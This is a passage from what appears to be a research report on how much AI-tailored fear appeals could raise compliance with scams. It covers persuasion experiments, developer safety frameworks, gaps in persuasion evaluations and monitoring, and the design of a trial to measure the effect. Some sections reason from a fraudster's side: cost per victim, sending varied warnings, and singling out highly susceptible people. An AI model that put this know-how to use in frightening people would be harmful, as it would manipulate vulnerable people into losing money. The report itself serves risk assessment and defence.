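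*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments by Zhongren Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate. In their simulations, persuading a voter cost $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But the traditional methods still reached more people, because it is hard to get many voters to engage with a political chatbot.

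The first half of that result is already out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On these figures, a chatbot gains more support overall if at least two-thirds as many people talk with it as would watch the video. That is hard to achieve, because the video lasted under a minute and required no response from viewers, whereas the typical conversation took seven turns and included over 600 words from the chatbot.

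The mock scam in Chicago supports the same conclusion. More than two-thirds of the targets never answered the phone or called back, so even persuading everyone who did would have raised compliance from 16.4% to at most 31.5%.

How far this limits tailored fear appeals depends on who sends them. A fraudster can use fear to get attention as well as to persuade, since a text about a stolen bank account is harder to ignore than one about immigration policy. At three cents per email, one extra victim who loses $700, the median loss from an imposter scam, would also roughly cover the cost of writing to about 23,000 people, though not the cost of collecting and hiding the money. Simon's objection hardly applies to a companion app or an assistant, because its users choose to open it every day.

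### What the fraud records could be missing

Another reply to the sceptics is that successful fraud is largely invisible. Greisman, an FTC official, told The Spokesman-Review that reported losses are only a fraction of actual ones. Victims may be too ashamed to report the fraud or may not know they were deceived, and those who report it can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote the message.

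Under-reporting makes the totals too low, but it doesn't by itself hide a trend. If people report one loss in ten every year, a doubling of real losses still doubles the reported ones. Changes in the reported figures are therefore some evidence of a trend, but that evidence is mixed. FTC data show that reports of government imposters rose 40% in 2025, partly because of texts about unpaid tolls, while losses rose only 17%. The average loss per report therefore fell by about a sixth, which looks more like the result of many more low-cost messages than of better persuasion. In the FBI's figures for people over 60, by contrast, losses from government impersonation grew slightly faster than complaints.

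Attribution is a harder problem. If a fraudster used a model to find out what someone feared and then phoned them personally, the victim's complaint would look like any other. The low figures for AI in frightening scams are therefore consistent with either hardly any use of tailored fear or a good deal of it. But such appeals are unlikely to have multiplied losses several times over already, because an increase that large should show up in the totals whether or not victims suspected AI.

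## An estimate of how much compliance could rise

Nobody has published an experiment that compares warnings fitted to each reader's own fears with a good generic warning and counts how many people comply, so any estimate has to combine separate results on fear and on tailoring. The estimate here starts from a calm message that 5% of people follow and uses the earlier formula to convert effect sizes into compliance.

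### The calculation

Tannenbaum and colleagues provide low, middle and high figures for the effect of fear: 0.14 for the general population, 0.29 overall, and 0.43 both for messages with an efficacy statement and for one-time actions.

A reasonable middle figure for the effect of tailoring is 0.15. Noar and colleagues found an effect of about this size in *Does tailoring matter?* (2007), a meta-analysis of printed health advice covering 58,454 people. The low figure of 0.02 comes from political conversations with language models, and the high figure of 0.35 comes from research by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues on matching messages to people's motives.

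| Effect of fear (d) | No tailoring | Tailoring adds 0.02 | Tailoring adds 0.15 | Tailoring adds 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| 0.29 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| 0.43 | 10.3% | 10.6% | 13.1% | 17.8% |

In the middle case, fear raises compliance by 3.2 percentage points and tailoring by another 2.3, to 10.5%. Together they roughly double it.

The increase depends heavily on how many people would follow the calm message. If only 1% would, a fear appeal raises compliance to 1.7%, and tailoring that appeal raises it further to 2.2%. If 20% would, the figures are 29.7% and 35.7%.

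For fraud, even 5% may be too high a starting point. In the mock scam in Chicago, close to 5% of older people gave part of their Social Security number after a frightening message. If fear had its average effect there, a calm version would have persuaded about 3%, and presumably even fewer would have sent money.

### Whether 0.29 is too high for fear

Some of Tannenbaum's comparison groups saw no message, whereas this estimate starts from people who saw a calm one. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of ways to write a persuasive message. They left out Tannenbaum's because it mixed different kinds of comparison group, and used 48 studies that compared strong threats with weak ones. The average effect was r = 0.10, or d of about 0.20. With that figure, fear raises compliance from 5% to 7.0%, and tailoring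 raises it to 9.0%. This estimate may be too low, since even a weak threat can frighten people a little.

The averages also mix attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014), Sheeran and colleagues found that making people feel more at risk changed intentions by d = 0.31 and behaviour by d = 0.23. Using the behaviour figure as the effect of fear lowers the estimate slightly, from 8.2% to 7.4%.

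The gap between intentions and behaviour was much wider when an intervention also raised response efficacy and self-efficacy, with an effect of 0.98 on intentions but 0.45 on behaviour. From a starting point of 5%, compliance would rise to 24% based on the effect on intentions, but to 10.6% based on the effect on behaviour. Forecasting compliance from intentions could therefore overestimate it by a factor of two. Even 10.6% may be too high, because Sheeran and colleagues included only experiments that had succeeded in making people feel more at risk.

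Recent research adds little evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in uptake. Results in chatbot experiments also depend on the outcome measured. Wei and colleagues describe studies of charitable giving in which changing an agent's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

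### Whether fear and tailoring add up

The table is based on the assumption that tailoring helps a frightening message as much as a calm one. This assumption would be wrong if fear and tailoring both work by making readers feel more at risk, because a worried reader already feels at high risk.

Tannenbaum's averages allow a rough check on whether two ways of strengthening a warning add up:

1. Messages that stressed neither severity nor susceptibility had an average effect of 0.12. Those that stressed only severity had 0.23, and those that stressed only susceptibility had 0.43.
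2. Stressing severity therefore seems to add 0.11, and stressing susceptibility 0.31.
3. If these gains add up, messages that stress both should average 0.12 + 0.11 + 0.31 = 0.54.
4. They actually averaged 0.39, which is 0.15 less.

The data fit perfect addition about as well as complete overlap. The shortfall looks like overlap, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.56, and the four averages come from different experiments.

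In Liberman and Chaiken's experiment on coffee, fear had the same effect on people whom the subject already concerned as on those it didn't. In a 2008 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, which Tannenbaum's team included, the effect averaged about 0.67 for people with low involvement in the subject and 0.72 for those with high involvement. These results favour addition. The small experiments by Powell and by Keller and Block do not, because fear worked less well in them when the threat was to the reader.

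How much tailoring raises compliance probably depends on what it changes. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, information fitted to someone's risk factors makes them feel more at risk. But only limited evidence suggests that such tailoring alone gets more people to attend cancer screening. Tailoring to the psychological factors behind people's behaviour seems to work better. Tailoring that addresses the reader's doubts about the remedy should therefore overlap less with the effect of fear.

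Experiments with language models can't settle this yet because, as Hölbling and colleagues point out, they almost always measure outcomes but not the psychological processes that lead to them.

The middle case would change as follows:

- If fear and tailoring add up fully, compliance is 10.5%.
- If half the benefit of tailoring overlaps with fear, it is 9.3%.
- If all of it overlaps, it is 8.2%, the same as for a generic fear appeal.
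- If fear stops working once the message is about the reader, only the 0.15 from tailoring remains, and compliance is 6.5%.

In the last case, the persuader would do better to send everyone the generic fear appeal.

### Wrong guesses and stronger fright

The 0.15 for tailoring comes mostly from programmes that asked people about themselves. A system that has to guess would gain less from tailoring. If it guessed as accurately as language models did on the questionnaire they predicted best, it would lose roughly 40% to 70% of the benefit, and compliance in the middle case would fall from 10.5% to between 8.8% and 9.5%.

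A wrong guess that offends people can do far more harm than a correct guess does good. In their 2025 experiment on political values, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimated that, compared with a neutral appeal, a liberal appeal made moderately liberal people like an organisation 0.07 standard deviations more, while a conservative appeal made them like it 1.05 standard deviations less. With those figures, guessing works better than a neutral appeal only if the system is right at least 94% of the time (1.05/1.12). A wrong guess about someone's fears should usually do less damage.

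The table has no row for an even more frightening message. If persuasion plateaus as fear increases, a persuader can't exceed these figures through fear alone, but the evidence for a plateau is weak.

### What could push compliance higher

Most of the figures in the table come from single messages. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations changed opinions 41% to 52% more than written messages from the same model. If the combined effect of fear and tailoring grew by the same proportion, compliance in the middle case would be 14% to 15%. But some of conversation's advantage may come from the model adapting to the person, so this calculation may count part of the benefit of tailoring twice.

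Repeating one warning seems to weaken it, but sending different warnings gives the persuader several chances. In the phishing trial at a US healthcare organisation, about 9% of employees clicked on a typical email, while 56% clicked on at least one of ten. If each employee had an independent 9% chance of clicking on each email, 1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 61% would have clicked at least once. The actual figure is close to this, so the clicks did not just come from the same few people.

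A chatbot that moved from one worry to another might likewise persuade many people who had ignored its first warning. But clicking a link costs nothing at the time, and people are likely to become suspicious of someone who keeps bringing up new dangers and asking for money.

An average can also hide a small group of very susceptible people. If 2% of people complied with a fear appeal 60% of the time and everyone else complied 7.1% of the time, the average would still be 8.2%, but a persuader who could identify the 2% would succeed with most of them. No experiment has found such a group, and anxious people do not seem to be one. But experiments rarely include the most vulnerable people, and a trial with a few hundred participants would contain only a handful of people from a group this small.

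### A higher rate or more people

Suppose a fraudster contacts 10,000 people with a message that 5% of them follow:

| Approach | People contacted | Compliance | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm message | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Tailored fear appeal, middle case | 10,000 | 10.5% | 1,050 |
| Tailored fear appeal, highest case | 10,000 | 17.8% | 1,780 |
| Calm message to ten times as many people | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |

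To match the last row without contacting more people, the fraudster would need a compliance rate of 50%. That requires a d of about 1.6, twice the largest combined effect in the scenario table. The extra 90,000 people may be less likely to comply, but even if only 1% of them did, the total would still be 1,400 people, more than in the middle case.

The benefit of tailoring alone is easier to match by sending more messages. Raising compliance from 8.2% to 10.5% produces as many victims as sending the generic fear appeal to 28% more people. When a message costs a few cents, an attacker may find it simpler to reach more people than to learn what each one fears.

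The compliance rate matters more when the audience is fixed. A company can only frighten the users it has, and someone who wants one administrator's password gains nothing by writing to other people. Small gains also matter with a large audience, as *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* notes about public health messages. In the middle case, tailoring gets about 2,300 more people to comply for every 100,000 contacted. AI could also increase both the audience and the rate. In the middle case, a tailored fear appeal to 100,000 people would produce 10,500 victims, 21 times as many as the calm message to 10,000.

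### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values, which give 10.5%.

| Input | Range | Compliance with a tailored fear appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of fear in one particular campaign | d = −0.86 to 1.32 | 1.4% to 43% |
| Compliance with the calm message | 1% to 20% | 2.2% to 35.7% |
| Benefit of tailoring | d = 0.02 to 0.35 | 8.5% to 14.4% |
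| Average effect of fear | d = 0.14 to 0.43 | 8.2% to 13.1% |
| Overlap between fear and tailoring | Fear adds nothing, to full addition | 6.5% to 10.5% |
| Accuracy of the system's guesses | 30% to 100% of the benefit kept | 8.8% to 10.5% |

The average absolute rise in compliance over many campaigns depends most on how many people would have complied anyway, which is poorly known for fraud. The relative increase depends much less on that starting rate. A tailored fear appeal persuades 2.2 times as many people as the calm message when the starting rate is 1%, and 1.8 times as many when it is 20%. How much of that increase comes from tailoring depends mainly on the third row, where the highest estimate is more than fifteen times the lowest.

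The effect of a single campaign is harder to predict than the average effect. The range in the first row comes from O'Keefe and Hoeken, who calculated where the effect of a stronger threat would probably fall in a new study. They did the same for 29 other choices, such as using humour or telling a story. For 28 of the 30, the range included both better and worse results, and specifying the audience or the type of message hardly narrowed it. A persuader therefore can't rely on general rules about whom to frighten and how. An AI system that sent several versions of a warning and recorded who complied could learn what works in its own campaign, if enough people complied to reveal a difference between the versions.

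## What persuasion evaluations measure and what a test of tailored fear needs

The most uncertain parts of the estimate are how much tailoring adds to the effect of a frightening message and whether that gain overlaps with the effect of fear. One large experiment could measure both. AI developers are the most likely to run it, since some already test how persuasive their models are before release. But their safety policies mostly cover large-scale manipulation of the public and contain little about frightening individuals one at a time.

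### What developers have promised

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets alert thresholds that prompt a closer look before a model reaches the full threshold. It may release a model that has reached the full threshold only if reviewers accept the remaining risk, based partly on a safety case (a written argument that the release is safe enough).

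Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how much change would be substantial. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, it also tracks a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. Manipulation has no such level, so a model that helped fraudsters use fear to take a few hundred dollars each from thousands of people might never reach a threshold.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion and limited the framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who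 thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing.

Tailored fear meets some of these criteria better than others. A payment to a fraudster is quick and hard to reverse, and a large enough trial could measure the effect. But each loss is small by the standards of these frameworks, and con artists used fear long before AI.

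In May 2026 OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as the main examples. The framework has three capability tiers for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

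Monitoring could detect a propaganda campaign in which many accounts spread similar material. Tailored warnings would be harder to spot, because each one differs and may read like ordinary advice, and the victim usually pays somewhere the developer can't see. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes over $1 billion in losses. The FBI recorded $798 million in losses from government impersonation in 2025, spread across more than 32,000 complaints, so AI could double this kind of fraud without causing any such incident.

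Anthropic has a voluntary policy and a separate one for complying with the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its December 2025 announcement of the framework did not mention manipulation among the risks, but a later Anthropic page on its voluntary commitments does.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2 of its manipulation threshold. In the test, which *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes, a model must run a campaign on a simulated social media platform despite moderators and opponents. One scenario involves discouraging people from voting. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to be too easy for current models and its targets are simulated. The result is even weaker evidence about tailored fear, because running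 a campaign on a platform is a different skill from frightening one person.

### What EU law requires

Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal techniques or exploits people's vulnerabilities only when this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that frightened someone into buying a £600 course might escape the ban, depending on how a court interpreted "significant".

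The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to comply with other parts of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's safety chapter concerns providers of the most advanced models. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, treats harmful manipulation as one of four primary risks in its template for a safety framework.

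Developers who sign the code agree to base their decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable (summarised in Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). They also agree to apply appropriate safeguards throughout the model's life (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). Neither commitment limits how persuasive a model may be. The code has probably still had an effect, because it gave OpenAI a reason to put manipulation back on its list.

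### What the existing tests would miss

Some tests check only whether a model tries to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured how often leading models attempted to persuade people on harmful topics. The follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that many models had readily agreed to persuade others to commit crimes, and that newer GPT and Claude models did better while Gemini did worse. These tests would miss most tailored fear appeals, because an unpaid bill, for example, isn't a harmful topic.

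Evaluations that count manipulative cues also cover ordinary topics, but the judge is given only the conversation, so it could miss a mild, accurate warning about what a person fears most.

Cue counts also seem to be a poor guide to persuasive effect. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful or beneficial goal, and in some it had a profile of the person. The team then analyzed the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and the results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

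That finding has a weakness because the team measured how much each person's belief changed but not in which direction. Someone who moved ten points away from the model's goal counted the same as someone who moved ten points towards it. The measure therefore can't show whether manipulative cues persuade some people and put others off.

A developer can cheaply run thousands of conversations with simulated users overnight, but a model playing a worried person isn't afraid and has no money to lose. Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict how far each real person's beliefs had moved. The correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5, so the predictions explained 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. These predictions may be good enough for choosing which messages to test on people, but they can't establish that a model is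 safe.

Of these methods, only trials with people measure compliance. Google bases its manipulation tests on the DeepMind experiments, and King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company was releasing the materials so that others could run them. As designed, the experiments can't isolate the effect of tailoring fear, because no one told the model what each participant was worried about and no group received the same warning about someone else's worry. Akbulut and colleagues also left out the use of a model to write material for other channels, such as a fraudster's emails. Results in one domain did not predict results in another, so a reassuring result on public policy is little evidence about fears for health or money.

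### A trial that could detect tailored fear

A better trial would vary fear and tailoring separately. Two weeks beforehand, participants rate how much they worry about each of about twenty everyday problems, such as losing photographs or missing a bill. The researchers then randomly assign each person to one of four groups, or cells:

| | The reader's own worry | Another participant's worry |
|---|---|---|
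| Moderate depicted fear | A | B |
| No depicted fear | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average result in its cell, the effect of fear is A − C when the message is about the reader's own worry and B − D when it is about someone else's. The difference between these effects, (A − C) − (B − D), is the interaction. It shows whether tailoring makes fear more or less effective. None of the earlier experiments could establish this reliably.

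Each message should go to both the person it was written for and someone who gave a low rating to the worry it raises. The two conditions then contain the same texts and differ only in who reads them. If a model wrote separate messages for each condition, the tailored ones might persuade more just because they were better written.

The two rows should have the same facts, the same length and the same assurance that the recommended action works. Only the vividness and emphasis should differ. Otherwise the frightening version could be more persuasive because it contains more information, since the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion in the contests between AI and human debaters.

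The recommended action should also be the same for everyone, for example opening a free advice page that covers all twenty problems. If the burglary message recommended a lock and the photograph message recommended a backup, people would be more likely to take the action that addressed their own worry even without a persuasive message.

This design lacks a good generic warning for comparison. A message about someone else's worry may be irrelevant to the reader, so it is easier to outperform. A fifth group should therefore receive a frightening warning about something that worries most people. Comparing that group with cell A would show what a persuader gains by learning individual fears.

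Tests should start with fixed messages, because in a free conversation the model might use fear mainly on people who resist. A later trial could add conversations to measure how much a model gains by adapting.

The main outcome is whether people open the page, and anyone who closes the message early should count as not complying. The researchers should ask how afraid people felt only afterwards, because asking first might make them suspicious. The answers would help explain a null result. If the frightening version left people in cell A no more afraid than those in cell C, the trial would provide little evidence about the effect of fear. A follow-up a month later could ask whether people had acted on the advice, whether they felt manipulated and whether they were still worried.

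### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To compare two groups on a continuous outcome, the number of people they need in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

For d = 0.10, this gives 2 × 7.84/0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. An interaction compares four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance. Detecting an interaction of 0.10 therefore takes about 3,140 people per cell, or about 12,500 across the four cells. The fifth group would need only about 1,050 people to detect a difference of 0.10 from cell A, because cell A would already have about 3,140.

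Larger interactions are much easier to detect. The next table takes the estimate's middle case, where fear has an effect of 0.29 and tailoring adds 0.15, and applies three of the ways the two effects might overlap.

| If this is true | Interaction (d) | People needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Fear stops working when the message is about the reader | −0.29 | 1,500 |
| All of tailoring's benefit overlaps with fear | −0.15 | 5,600 |
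| Half of tailoring's benefit overlaps with fear | −0.075 | 22,300 |

The interaction could also be positive. If fear works only when the danger matters to the reader, as the extended parallel process model implies, cell B would do no better than cell D, and the interaction could be as large as 0.29. A trial of 1,500 people could detect either extreme.

These numbers are too low for a yes-or-no outcome such as opening a page, especially when few people comply. Using the earlier conversion formula, a simple comparison of two groups needs the following numbers to detect d = 0.10:

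| Compliance with the calm message | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9,300 |
| 20% | 2,800 |
| 50% | 1,900 |

An easy action is more practical to test because it requires fewer participants. Testing the interaction takes roughly 15,000 people if about half comply with the calm message, but could take over 70,000 if only 5% do. The sample also has to allow for dropouts. If 30% of people ignore the follow-up, getting 12,500 complete answers requires starting with about 18,000 participants. A study of that size would be expensive but possible, since some earlier experiments on AI persuasion were at least as large.

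The researchers should also decide in advance whether to measure the interaction in odds or in percentage points. Suppose fear raises compliance from 5% to 8% when the message uses someone else's worry, and from 7% to 11.1% when it uses the reader's own. The odds ratio is about 1.65 in both cases, so there is no interaction in odds. In percentage points, fear adds 3 points with someone else's worry and 4.1 with the reader's own. A psychologist might prefer to use odds, but the number of victims depends on the change in percentage points.

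A statistically insignificant result would not show that tailoring is harmless. With 1,570 people per group and an observed difference of zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.07 to 0.07. An effect at the upper end would raise compliance from 5% to 5.6%, or about 6,000 more people per million. A developer claiming safety should state beforehand how large an effect it would tolerate and show that the whole interval lies below it.

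### The ethics of frightening participants

The people who matter most in such a trial are also the easiest to hurt. Researchers can protect people with anxiety disorders by excluding them, but then the result doesn't apply to them. If screening removed the very susceptible 2% in the earlier invented example, average compliance would fall only from 8.2% to 7.1%, and the researchers wouldn't learn that the group existed.

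Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and they used small losses as an indicator of larger ones. A review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video and read an explanation of the deception, and had to take a quiz to check their understanding. Such a debriefing works well for false beliefs, because a person who learns that a charity was fictitious can stop believing in it. Fear is harder to undo, because the message that caused it may be true. If a message correctly reminds someone that their savings would last two months, a debriefing can't change that fact.

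Consent is another difficulty, because warning people that a message may frighten them could weaken its effect. In Fukada's 1983 experiment, fear appeals still worked on people who knew that the message was meant to persuade them, so a general warning would probably not ruin the trial. Participants should also choose which worries to share. Inferring worries from private messages would be more realistic but much more intrusive.

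One way to include anxious people is to study warnings they would receive anyway. Clinics already write to patients who miss appointments, and some are very anxious. A trial could compare two accurate versions of the letter, with clinicians checking on patients and stopping the trial if it distressed them. This would measure only honest fear appeals, but it would show whether anxious people respond differently.

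King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs. Until someone solves that problem, researchers will have to rely on substitutes, each of which is likely to be wrong in a different way:

- Harmless requests, such as opening an advice page, give people little reason to be suspicious. They probably overstate how many would send money. They are more useful for comparing messages than for predicting compliance with a fraud.
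- Mild worries cause little distress, but they may be too weak to make anyone deny the danger or avoid the message. A trial limited to them could miss a backfire that occurs at higher levels of fear, and could equally miss the panic that leads some fraud victims to pay.
- Simulated people can't be hurt, so researchers can test severe threats on them. The results show what a model expects frightened people to do, which nobody can check without frightening people.

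The best of these options is to combine harmless requests with mild but real worries, because at least the fear and the behaviour are genuine. Simulations are still useful beforehand for discarding messages that are confusing or far too frightening.

### From a result to a decision

Neither a cue count nor an average effect is enough to decide whether a model is safe. In a hypothetical example, two models each have a million conversations. The first uses tailored fear in 30% of them, and each use raises harmful compliance by half a percentage point. The second uses it in 2%, but each use raises harmful compliance by ten points. The first model causes about 1,500 additional harmful decisions and the second about 2,000, although the first would look fifteen times worse by cue count.

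Which number matters more depends on who is using the model. Propensity matters a great deal in ordinary conversations, where nobody has asked the model to frighten anyone. A fraudster will instruct the model to frighten people, so whether it complies and how well the result works matter more in that case.

A trial should also report results separately by how anxious participants were beforehand, because an average can hide a small, very susceptible group. These comparisons need even larger samples. Manipulation can also be harmful when it persuades few people. Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails.

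The trial's pattern of results could help a developer choose safeguards. Google's list of options includes further safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and fixing the tricks that people use to get around a model's restrictions. Some would suit particular findings better than others:

| Finding | Safeguard it would support |
|---|---|
| Fear works about equally well whoever's worry it is | Train the model to describe dangers in proportion, and monitor for exaggeration |
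| Fear works mainly on the reader's own worry | Stop the model from using remembered worries in sales or fundraising |
| People comply at once but regret it at the follow-up | Make an assistant wait before sending a payment that follows a warning |
| A few people respond very strongly | Watch for repeated warnings to the same user, and limit them |

The developer would then need to repeat the trial with the safeguard on, because a rule against exaggeration might lead the model to use true but more upsetting claims instead.

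Safeguards in one model also don't protect people from other models that lack them. Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. One such defence against fraud is for banks to delay unusual payments, which works whichever model wrote the fraudulent warning.
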